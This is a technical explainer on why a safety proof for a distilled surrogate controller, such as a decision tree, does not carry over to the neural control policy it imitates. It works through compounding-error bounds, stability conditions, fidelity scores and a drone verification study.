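# Safety guarantees of a verified distilled controller and of the neural policy it copies

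## What a proof about the surrogate proves

A neural control policy is a neural network that steers a machine. Many times a second, it receives the machine's state and outputs an action. For a pole balanced on a cart, the state is the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle changes, and an action might be a push to the left. Engineers mostly get such networks from reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error until its actions earn a high average reward. A network with a high average reward can still fail sometimes, so where a failure could hurt somebody, engineers want a proof that the machine never enters a dangerous state from any permitted start. For networks of useful size, that proof often takes too much computation to be practical.

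A common way around this is to train a simpler surrogate, usually a decision tree, a short program or a smaller network, to imitate the original neural policy ("the network"), and then prove the surrogate safe. Training the surrogate on the network's actions is called distillation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a well-known method called VIPER. VIPER fits a tree to recorded runs of the network, runs the tree as the controller, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

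Strictly speaking, verifying the tree proves nothing about the network, because a safety proof applies only to the controller that was verified.

### Proofs about closed loops

Safety is a property of the closed loop, which consists of the controller and the physical system together, where each action changes the state the controller receives next. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2019) describes the environment as a system with an open slot for a controller. A program and a neural network placed in that slot form two different closed loops, with different trajectories.

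Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define safety as the requirement that, from every allowed start, the state always stays outside the unsafe set. Checking the controller one decision at a time is not enough to prove this, because errors that are harmless at each step can add up to a collision over many steps.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the two usual ways to prove safety. One computes the reachable set, meaning all states the closed loop can reach from the allowed starting states, and checks that it does not touch the unsafe set. The computation begins with the whole set of starting states, applies the controller and the physics to every member to get the set of states one step later, and repeats. Tools can rarely compute these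 sets exactly, so they enclose them in slightly larger shapes such as boxes. If the enlarged set avoids the unsafe set, the real one does too, but an overlap may be a false alarm. Proofs of this kind often cover only a fixed number of steps.

The other way looks for an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Zhu and colleagues give three conditions under which such a set amounts to a safety proof:

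- it contains every allowed starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in it, one step of the closed loop leads back into it.

The last condition is an induction step, so checking one time step covers all future time. Control theorists often describe the set with a barrier function, a formula that is negative inside the set and positive outside.

### Why trees and programs are easier

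Both computations need the controller's action on a whole region of states at once, which is much easier to get from a tree. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests ending in a leaf, and in the simplest trees each leaf holds one fixed action. Such a tree divides a box of states into smaller boxes, each with a single action. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees this way. It cuts each box along the tree's splits, computes where the physics takes each piece under its action, and collects the results. The cutting is exact for boxes, so only the physics needs an enclosure. A program that consists of one linear formula is even easier to handle.

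Networks have no such map. Marzari and colleagues point out that deciding whether a network can output an unsafe action anywhere in a region is NP-hard even for a single step, and exact solvers can need time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Verifying the closed loop requires solving that problem again at every step, with enclosures that get looser as the steps accumulate.

Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to verify a tree and a network on a single-step property, which is how far a state in the video game Pong can shift before the controller's action changes. A tree with 769 nodes took under three seconds per state. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved a good deal since those 2018 results, although Marzari and colleagues still call scalability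 the dominant bottleneck for closed loops. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* by converting networks into trees that compute exactly the same function. The trees were up to 21 times faster to verify on one standard benchmark and up to twice as fast on another, so a controller's form affects verification time even when its behaviour is identical.

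Although trees are easier to verify, verifying them is still difficult. On the cart-and-pole benchmark, earlier proofs for trees had covered 10 steps. König and colleagues, who trained their trees without a network as teacher, reached an average of at least 92.7 steps out of 200 after using the verifier's counterexamples to repair the trees. A high reward did not guarantee a proof. None of the trees with near-maximal reward passed verification for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27, although some of these failures may be false alarms of the kind described above.

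### A worked example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to see where the network drops out. Let

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

where x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) is the controller's action. The system is safe while |x| is at most 1, and it starts somewhere with |x| at most 0.5. Without control (u = 0) each step multiplies x by 1.2, and a start at 0.5 is past 1 after four steps. Imagine a network, too large to verify, that seems to keep x near zero, and a surrogate that came out of distillation as u = −0.7x.

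Substituting the surrogate's formula gives

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t),

so x halves at every step. The reachable set shrinks from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.25, 0.25] to [−0.125, 0.125] and never comes near 1. For the invariant version, take all states with |x| at most 0.5. That set contains every start and no unsafe state, and one step from anywhere in it ends with |x| at most 0.25, which is inside the set again. The surrogate is safe for all time.

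This argument does not involve the network. It uses only one fact about a controller, the formula u = −0.7x, which it applies at every step to show that the state halves. If the controller is instead the network, whose action in state x is N(x), the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + N(x(t)). The halving no longer follows, because nobody has established what N(x) is.

Two made-up networks show that a safety proof about the surrogate does not establish that the original network is safe. Real networks are not linear, but linear ones keep the arithmetic short. If N(x) = −0.4x, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and the closed loop is safe. If N(x) = −0.1x, each step multiplies x by 1.1, and a start at 0.5 crosses the limit at the eighth step. The proof about the surrogate is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to determine which of the two networks one has.

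The proof does not show that the two controllers are close to each other. To object that distillation from −0.1x would never have produced −0.7x, which is probably right, is to assume that they are. This assumption may well be true, but someone still has to show it, and for more states than those in the training data.

Zhu and colleagues proved a distilled program safe for a pendulum task and warned that such a proof "does not automatically lift" to the neural network it was distilled from. In a stricter version of the task, the network by itself entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1,000 runs. It had been trained for wider limits, so these failures are unsurprising, but they show that a network can perform well under its training conditions and still lack a property that someone later wants to prove.

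The mismatch can also make the surrogate look worse than the network. When Bastani and colleagues verified a 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong, the solver found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. One of their two repairs was to add a node to the tree by hand, after which they could prove that the tree never loses. They wrote of the network that "we have no way of knowing if other counterexamples exist". The proof covers only the repaired tree, which includes a rule that did not come from the network.

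### The missing premise

Write s(x) for the surrogate's action in state x. To get from "the surrogate is safe" to "the network is safe", an argument needs this:

> For every state x that the closed loop can reach with the network in control, the relation between N(x) and s(x) is strong enough to keep the safety proof valid.

The relation between the network and the surrogate could be equality, a difference below some number, or something weaker. It has to hold in every state the network reaches, and these differ from the states the surrogate reaches. In the example, the surrogate is within 0.25 of zero after one step, while the network −0.4x may still be at 0.4. Small differences can also accumulate and carry the network into states that the surrogate never visits.

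Finding out which states the network reaches is the verification problem that was too hard, but the relation can instead be established on a region large enough to contain those states. In the example, the region is |x| at most 0.5. If the relation guarantees that the network's action leads from any state in the region back into the region, then a network that starts there stays there, by the same induction as before. The relation must hold at every point of the region, not just at a sample of points.

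Published work sometimes verifies a surrogate without proving that the result applies to the original network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the networks of a simulated drone team into trees that agreed with them on 97.9% of held-out samples, then verified a probabilistic model built from the trees. They state that this verifies an abstraction, "not neural policies directly", and they connect the two by simulating the networks and comparing the results. The simulations provide evidence about the networks, but it is test evidence, and the formal proof does not strengthen it.

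There are three sound ways to deal with the missing premise. The first is to deploy the surrogate instead of the network, which makes the premise unnecessary. The second is to bound the deviation N(x) − s(x), the difference between the two actions in the same state, throughout the region and show that the proof still holds with action errors of that size. The third is to check equivalence by showing that, in every state of the region, the network takes the same action as the surrogate, or at least one that keeps the proof valid. The exact conversion by Chang and colleagues falls under the third, because they verify the tree and run the network, and the two agree by construction.

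In the example, the network −0.4x deviates from the surrogate by 0.3x, which is at most 0.15 in size on the region. For the network −0.1x, the deviation is 0.6x, which is at most 0.3 in size. Whether a deviation is small enough depends on the proof's margin, the largest action error for which the proof still holds.

### When the original has the proof

Much of the relevant mathematics comes from studies of the reverse case, where the original controller has a proof and the neural network that copies it does not. The original is a model predictive controller (MPC), which at every step solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future and applies the first action of the best plan. Control theorists know how to prove such controllers safe and stable, but the optimisation can be too slow for cheap hardware, so engineers train a neural network to copy the controller.

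Here too, carrying a guarantee from one controller to the other requires a bound on how much their actions differ. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, define the error e(x) as the original's action minus the copy's action, and treat it as a disturbance on the control input. The original's guarantees carry over to the copy if the size of e(x) stays below a fixed bound for every x in the permitted region. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) also treats running the copy as running the original with a bounded disturbance added. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) computes the largest error between a stable original and its copy, and uses it to derive the copy's stability.

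These results can be used for surrogates because deviation is symmetric. The size of N(x) − s(x) equals the size of s(x) − N(x), so a bound on it holds no matter which controller came first or which one learned from the other. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) bounds the error between a given MPC and a given network, and also constructs an MPC that lies as close as possible to an existing network. The safety argument depends instead on which controller has the safety proof and which one runs.

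The margin, however, is a property of the verified controller alone. Alsmeier and colleagues choose the error bound first, then design the original controller with tightened limits on states and actions so that errors up to the bound cannot break the real limits. A tree distilled from a network isn't designed this way, so someone has to work out its margin afterwards, and that margin may be smaller than the deviation.

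## How small disagreements grow in closed loop

A distilled surrogate usually agrees with the network in nearly every tested state, but the few disagreements can matter in closed loop. Each action changes the state in which the controller chooses next, so its mistakes carry over. In many other uses of machine learning, such rare errors are negligible. If a classifier mislabels one photograph in a thousand, that error doesn't make it more likely to mislabel the next.

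*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a car in a video game. A person drives some laps while a program records screen images and steering angles, and a linear regression learns to predict the angle from the image. The predictions are accurate, even on images held out of training. Yet when the regression steers, the car fails three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data of the same kind fixes this. A small steering error sends the car toward the edge of the road, where the person hardly ever drove. The next image therefore looks unlike the training images, the next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further.

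Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs a model meets in use follow a different distribution from the inputs it trained on. Here the model causes the shift itself. (Researchers in imitation learning call the original controller the expert. In distillation the expert is the network, and the surrogate is the learner.)

### When every disagreement is fatal

Suppose the surrogate and the network choose among a few discrete actions, such as left and right. At each step they have a 0.1% chance of disagreeing, independently of the other steps, and every disagreement destroys the machine. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 20 actions per second, is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so 63% of runs end in failure. Keeping failures below 1% of runs would require a disagreement rate of about one step in 100,000.

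This calculation depends heavily on whether the disagreements are independent. Suppose someone replays 1,000-step runs of the network and finds that the surrogate would have disagreed in 0.1% of all steps. At that rate, the surrogate fails in only 0.1% of runs if the disagreements all fall in one run out of a thousand, but it fails in every run if each contains exactly one.

### The quadratic bound for plain imitation

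Most disagreements do less harm than that, so researchers usually add up costs instead of counting crashes. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each step off the road. Write J(s) and J(N) for the expected total cost of a run of H steps with the surrogate or the network in control. Let ε be the average share of steps, along runs of the network, at which the surrogate would choose a different action. In plain imitation the surrogate trains only on the network's own runs, so ε is the error that one can measure there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the run's length:

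J(s) ≤ J(N) + H²ε.

The bound follows from comparing the two controllers when they start in the same state and face the same random disturbances. As long as they agree, they pass through the same states, so the surrogate's first disagreement happens in a state that the network also visits, where ε applies. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore at most Hε, the sum of ε over the H steps. After the first disagreement, the surrogate may be in any state, and the data contain nothing about how it behaves there. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most H. Multiplying Hε by H gives the bound.

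*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that never recovers from its first error. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the learner loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps of an H-step run, counting step t itself. With ε at 0.1%, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in a run of 100, 18.8 in a run of 200 and 368 in a run of 1,000. Doubling a short run roughly quadruples the loss. If each error affected only its own step, the expected losses would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

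On some problems the cost does grow with H², so the square is not an artefact of a loose derivation. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that any learning algorithm, given N recorded runs and |S| possible states, has an extra cost of order |S|H²/N on some problem. In a state missing from the recorded runs, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads.

If we measure only whether the machine fails during a run, each run counts at most once, so the first half of the derivation is enough to show that the failure probabilities of the two controllers differ by at most Hε. If a proof shows that the surrogate never fails within H steps, the network therefore fails in at most a fraction Hε of runs. This is a useful guarantee for the network only if ε is known and Hε is below 1. With ε at 0.1% and H at 1,000 steps, the bound is 100%.

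### Training on the surrogate's own states

Covariate shift suggests an obvious remedy, which is to collect training data where the surrogate actually goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the network, record its action in every state it visits, and train a surrogate on these pairs.
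2. Run the surrogate, and for every state it visits record the action that the network would have taken there.
3. Add the new pairs to all earlier data and train a new surrogate on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

Step 2 is laborious for a human expert, but a network can label any number of states. The procedure therefore suits distillation, and VIPER builds on it. In the driving game, DAgger reduced failures per lap to nearly zero with the same number of labelled examples as plain imitation.

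The guarantee depends on how expensive a single mistake is. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine hybrid controllers in which the surrogate acts for the first t steps and the network acts for the rest. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single action. If the two agree in that state, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the cost rises by at most u. Going from t = 0 (all network) to t = H (all surrogate) therefore gives

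J(s) ≤ J(N) + uHε,

where ε is now the disagreement rate in the states that the surrogate visits. If the network can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to H. Where a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as H and the quadratic bound returns. Bastani and colleagues give the cart and pole as an example: once the pole has hit the ground, all later reward is gone.

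DAgger's theorem also shows that a low ε is attainable. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the surrogates has an extra cost of at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best available surrogate on the data from all rounds. If no surrogate of the chosen kind can imitate the network well on those data, ε stays large and the theorem is of little use. The theorem also requires an online learning method that works for convex losses. Bastani and colleagues point out that the loss for decision trees is not convex, so no known method gives trees this guarantee and VIPER relies on a heuristic. Rajaraman and colleagues found that the ability to query the expert does not help on every problem, because the worst-case error remains of the same order as with plain imitation.

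These bounds apply to the surrogate's cost. Bounding the network's cost from a verified surrogate requires swapping the two policies in the hybrid argument. Then ε is the disagreement rate in states that the network visits, and u is the cost of letting the network take one action before the surrogate takes over. ε therefore has to be measured on the network's own runs, which DAgger collects only in its first round, and the surrogate has to be the policy that can recover after a disagreement.

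### Better agreement, lower reward

Since u is a worst case over all states, it doesn't show how much worse some mistakes are than others. Bastani and colleagues built an example with two surrogates in which the one that agrees more with the network performs far worse.

In a simple example, the states form a row numbered from −99 to 99, and the controller starts at 0. It can move left or right, and in state −98 it can also move down to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 300 points, reaching the right end of the row earns slightly less, say 299.5, and everything else earns nothing. The best policy, which represents the network here, goes left to state −98 and then down.

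A surrogate that always goes left copies this policy up to state −98, misses the turn, runs into the left end and earns 0. It disagrees with the policy in only one of the 100 states it visits. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees in 99 of its 100 states, agreeing only at the right end, where it has no other choice, but it earns 299.5. Lengthening the row can bring the left-going surrogate's agreement arbitrarily close to 100% without raising its reward above 0.

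Because of such cases, VIPER gives more weight to mistakes that lose more reward. In the theory behind it, this weighting also removes the factor u from the bound, because the weights already account for the lost reward. A surrogate can perform well despite errors in harmless states if it is accurate in the critical ones. But because the weights come from the reward, they protect safety only as far as the reward penalises unsafe behaviour.

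### Continuous actions and incremental stability

Counting disagreements does not work for continuous actions such as steering angles and motor forces. Two controllers with continuous outputs practically never produce exactly the same number, so even an excellent copy disagrees in 100% of states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which a learner recovers a function from n exact samples to within about 1/n, yet its expected rate of exact mismatches is still 100%. Rounding all actions to a grid would allow counting again, but the rounding is itself an action error that can also grow. A tree whose leaves hold fixed actions does this kind of rounding. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses imitation with rounded actions and finds that stable dynamics reduce this growth.

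What matters for continuous actions is how the physical system responds to a small push. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong notion of stability with a long name, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take two copies of a system, one with states x(t) and actions u(t), the other with states x′(t) and actions u′(t). The system has this property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for all starts and all action sequences,

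|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C·ρ^t·|x(1) − x′(1)| + C·Σ ρ^(t−k)·|u(k) − u′(k)|,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to t. The first term covers a difference in the starting states and the second covers differences in the actions. Both fade exponentially, since ρ is below 1. "Incremental" means that the definition compares two trajectories with each other and not with a fixed target.

The definition applies to the physical system alone (open-loop stability) or with a controller attached (closed-loop stability). In the closed-loop case, u(t) is an input added to the controller's action. The system from the worked example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), is unstable in open loop because any difference grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. With the surrogate u = −0.7x attached, differences halve at every step, so the closed loop satisfies the definition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. An action error of 0.01 at every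 step then moves the state by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02, however long the run.

### Exponential growth in stable systems

One might expect imitation to be easy if the physical system is stable by itself and also stable with the expert in control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it need not be. They compare the training error, meaning the difference between the two controllers' actions added up along the expert's runs, with the execution error, meaning the extra cost when the learner runs. Their Theorem 1 describes a family of problems in which all systems and experts are smooth and stable in both senses, and in which a learner can make the training error small. Every learning method that produces a "simple" policy nevertheless has, on at least one problem in the family, an execution error of at least a constant times

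1.05^H × (the attainable training error).

The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a cap that depends on how steep and how curved the learned policy is allowed to be. A policy counts as simple if its action is a smooth function of the current state alone, apart from any random noise, which must have the same distribution in every state. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's runs, including reinforcement learning on recorded data, so changing the training loss does not avoid the problem.

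The proof rests on two systems that the expert's data cannot tell apart. Their state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the action of two numbers, v and w. With one choice of the paper's free parameter, the systems and their experts are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| next p | 1.2p + 0.3q + v | −0.95p + 0.3q + v |
| next q | −0.3p + 0.6q + w | 0.6q + w |
| expert's v | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.95p − 0.3q |
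| expert's w | 0.3p | 0 |

Without any control, both systems settle to zero. With its own expert, each system has next p = 0 and next q = 0.6q, which is also stable. If all demonstrations start with p = 0, then p stays at 0, the recorded actions are v = −0.3q and w = 0, and q shrinks by the same factor in both systems. The recordings are therefore identical and contain no information about how the expert reacts when p is not zero.

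A linear learner that reproduces the expert's actions must use v = ap − 0.3q, where it has to guess the number a. Substituting this gives next p = (1.2 + a)p in system A and next p = (−0.95 + a)p in system B. The two factors differ by 2.15, so for any a, at least one has an absolute value of at least 1.075. In that system, any small error in p grows by at least 7.5% per step, which makes it nearly 1,400 times larger after 100 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems, but it would not have imitated the expert. In system A, feedback through q keeps p from growing, and the imitated action v = −0.3q cancels that feedback.

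The full proof also needs something to move p away from zero, so half the runs start in a separate region where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate from finite data. The learner's error there becomes the first small p. The argument about the factor a also extends to smooth nonlinear learners, such as neural networks, because a smooth policy is almost linear close to zero.

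In experiments on this construction, the learned policies' error on held-out expert data kept falling during training, while their performance in actual runs got worse. Because the system damps random actions, they did better than any of the learned policies.

A tree's output jumps at every split, so the tree is not smooth and Theorem 1 does not apply to it. This offers little reassurance, because the non-smooth policies that Simchowitz and colleagues show to avoid this error growth are specially designed, unlike an ordinary tree. Their Theorem 4 also covers systems that are unstable without control, such as a balanced pole, and applies to any policy, including trees and policies with memory. The growth factor there is 2^H, again up to a cap, although the construction needs more state dimensions as the runs get longer.

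### What prevents the growth

A learned policy that stabilises the system avoids the exponential factor. By Lemma 2.1 in the same paper, if the closed loop with the learned policy is incrementally stable with constants C and ρ, and the policy's action changes at most L times as fast as the state, then the execution error is at most (2 + L)·C/(1 − ρ) times the training error. For the surrogate u = −0.7x, that multiplier is 2.7/0.5 = 5.4. Suppose the surrogate's action differs from the network's by 0.001 on average over 1,000-step runs controlled by the network. The differences add up to 1, so the expected total costs of the two controllers differ by at most 5.4, when a run can cost up to 1,000.

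Better data can also help. The recordings in the proof never vary in *p*, so they leave *a* undetermined. In Theorem 5, Simchowitz and colleagues assume instead that the expert's states are spread over all directions and that the expert stabilises the system. The execution error of plain imitation with a smooth policy then grows only linearly with the horizon. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a linear version. If the states vary with a standard deviation of at least σ in every direction, the error in the learned gain (the matrix that turns states into actions) is at most the training error divided by σ. With σ = 0.1 and a root-mean-square training error of 0.005, the gain is off by at most 0.05. In the two-system example, σ is zero, so this result gives no bound.

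Good experts rarely produce such varied data, because they keep the state in a narrow range. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions during part of the data collection, so that the data also include recoveries. They proved that this prevents exponential growth when the expert's closed loop is stable, even if the system is unstable without the expert. Adding noise doesn't require repeatedly querying the expert, as DAgger does, and it did about as well as the iterative methods on a simulated running robot. When the expert is a neural network, engineers can easily add noise to its actions in a simulator.

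Zhang and colleagues also studied action chunking, a common practice in robotics in which a policy outputs several actions at once and the robot executes them all before observing the state again. If the physical system is stable in open loop, its damping shrinks errors during each chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to react wrongly. They proved that sufficiently long chunks then keep errors from growing exponentially. If the system is unstable, errors grow during each chunk because the policy can't correct them. In x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), an error more than quadruples over an eight-step chunk.

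It is unclear how often real tasks meet the stability condition. Zhang and colleagues argue that robot arms often do, because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions that the policy commands. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by injecting a small action error and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. The measurement was inconclusive in most states, but where it was conclusive, growth was more common than shrinkage. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Goyal also found that short measuring windows can overstate the growth over longer ones, so the rates are rough, but they give little reason to assume stability everywhere.

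The success of chunking in practice is not good evidence for that assumption either. Engineers often justify long chunks on the grounds that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) confirmed that chunking reduces compounding errors. But on a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, policies that chose one action at every step from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking policies or better. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary one, so the smaller number of decisions cannot be the explanation.

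### The lower bound needs unknown dynamics

In the two-system example, the learner would have no difficulty if it knew which system was the real one. If it is system A, any a between −2.2 and −0.2 makes p shrink, and a = −1.2 brings it to zero in one step. Simchowitz and colleagues note in Remark 3.1 that, more generally, Theorem 1 depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, meaning the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. A learner that knows the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise the system, and Lemma 2.1 would then rule out exponential growth, although the search might take a lot of computation.

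Knowing the dynamics helps with discrete actions too. When the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm uses the known dynamics to reduce the worst-case error from order |S|H²/N to at most order |S|H^1.5/N.

A safety proof for a closed loop always assumes a model of the dynamics, which the learner in Theorem 1 lacks. The theorem limits what can be concluded from a surrogate's agreement with the network on recorded runs. It does not rule out a proof that uses the model, whether the proof is about the surrogate or about the difference between the two controllers.

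Good performance doesn't show that a controller is stable, so someone still has to check. On the cart-and-pole task, Bastani and colleagues had a network and a tree that both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required that the pole stay up. When a network is too large to verify, its size makes stability hard to check, just as it does safety. Lemma 2.1 requires stability only when the surrogate is in control, which is easier to check. But the lemma bounds an average cost using an average deviation, and a safety proof for the network needs a deviation bound that holds in every state of the region.

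## What a fidelity score can and cannot show

Distillation studies often report a fidelity score instead of a deviation bound. Fidelity is the share of tested states on which the surrogate and the network agree or, for continuous actions, their average difference on those states. A network can be unsafe even with a score of 100%, so a high score does not prove that the surrogate's safety proof also holds for the network. Whether the score supports that conclusion at all depends on which controller was running when the states were recorded, whether the score is an average or a maximum, and whether the tests included disturbances such as gusts of wind.

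### Perfect agreement and a single push

Take the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), which is safe while |x| is at most 1 and starts with |x| at most 0.5. The surrogate u = −0.7x halves the state at every step. Suppose the network is

N(x) = −0.7x if |x| ≤ 0.5, and N(x) = 0 if |x| > 0.5.

Training could produce a network like this if it never visited states beyond 0.5, because it would not have constrained the network's actions there. The jump at 0.5 only simplifies the arithmetic. A continuous network whose action fades to zero between 0.5 and 0.51 would fail in the same way.

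Without disturbances, fidelity is 100% and the network is safe. From any permitted start, its first action brings the state to within 0.25 of zero, and the state never leaves the region where the network and the surrogate have identical formulas. The surrogate's safety proof therefore also applies to the network. A 100% score on sampled states alone would not justify this conclusion.

Suppose a run starts at x = 0.5 and a gust pushes the state up by 0.3 in the first step only. Without the gust, either controller would halve the state to 0.25, so with it the state reaches 0.55 under both.

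| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x with the surrogate | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| x with the network | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

The surrogate recovers. The network does nothing beyond 0.5, so the state grows by 20% per step and passes the limit at step 5.

The surrogate stays safe under a push of up to 0.3 at every step, because the states with |x| at most 0.6 then form an invariant set (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6). An engineer could prove this, measure 100% fidelity on undisturbed runs, and still be wrong about the network, which is only safe against pushes of up to 0.25. If a proof covers disturbances, the fidelity comparison has to cover the states that those disturbances can produce.

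### Whose runs the states come from

The same push shows how much the score depends on which controller is running. Suppose we record 100 states with the surrogate in control, starting at 0.5 with the push in the first step, and compute what the network would have done in each. The two controllers differ only at 0.55, so fidelity is 99%. With the network in control, the run passes through 0.5, 0.55, 0.66, 0.79 and 0.95 before it becomes unsafe. The controllers agree on only the first of these five states, so fidelity is 20%. Fidelity measured with the surrogate in control can therefore be 99% even when the network would have become unsafe after the same start and push.

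A claim about the network needs a fidelity score measured on the network's own runs, but DAgger and VIPER collect most of their data from runs of the surrogate.

### Averages hide the states that matter

One bad state can be enough to break a safety proof, but fidelity is an average and can be high despite it. Suppose an aircraft needs to turn in 2% of the tested states, and the surrogate chooses wrongly in half of these but correctly everywhere else. Its fidelity is 99%, while a controller that never turns would score 98%.

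The same happens with continuous actions. In the surrogate's run above, the controllers' actions differ by 0.385 at x = 0.55 and are identical in the other 99 states, so the average difference is about 0.004. The largest difference found, 0.385, would be much more informative, but it covers only the tested states. Over the whole safe range, the largest difference is 0.7, at |x| = 1, which no test run reached.

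### A study that tested the networks too

In their drone study, Farooq and Iqbal went further than most by also running the original networks. In their main experiment, five simulated drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step a drone stays put or moves, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within range. They took 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 recorded episodes and fitted a decision tree for each drone. Given only raw observations, the trees matched the networks in 78.2% of cases. With hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, they reached 97.9% on 20,000 held-out pairs.

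Farooq and Iqbal then turned the trees into a probabilistic model and used the model checker PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in such models, to check 18 properties. Sixteen met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. Finally they ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes with random starts (a Monte Carlo test) and compared the results:

| Event | Model built from the trees | Networks in simulation | Gap in percentage points |
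|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |
| Team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |

The three safety gaps are at most 0.6 points, and all three favor the networks over the model. Farooq and Iqbal describe these gaps as within the 95% confidence intervals, but in their table each gap exceeds the margin beside it (0.09, 0.26 and 0.29 points). The last gap is about twice its margin, so the differences are probably real, though small. Gaps ranged from 0.1 to 4.4 points at the same fidelity of 97.9%, so nobody could have inferred the size of a gap from the score.

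The paper explains the small safety gaps by where the trees and the networks disagree. About 68% of the disagreements occur in crowded areas, and only 7% occur when another drone is within two cells. Whether that 7% is reassuring depends on how rare such close encounters are. If they made up 1% of all states, the disagreement rate there would be seven times the average.

The networks collided in about 20 of the 10,000 simulated episodes, which puts their failure rate at roughly 0.2% when the drones start at uniformly random positions on this grid. The grid world follows fixed rules, with no wind or motor faults, so the test provides little evidence about how the networks handle disturbances. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts, or starts near the boundary, could give different results.

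None of this proves anything about the networks. The study's only worst-case bound adds the earlier term Hε, here 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, to the verified collision probability. The sum is greater than 1, so it places no limit on the networks' collision probability. The 0.3% figure is not a strict upper limit for the trees either, because the model represents neighbouring drones by statistics from another 1,000 simulated runs, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this errs on the safe side.

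### What failure-free runs establish

Many tests find no failures. If n independent runs all succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is because runs that each fail with probability p all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. Ten thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.03%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million runs.

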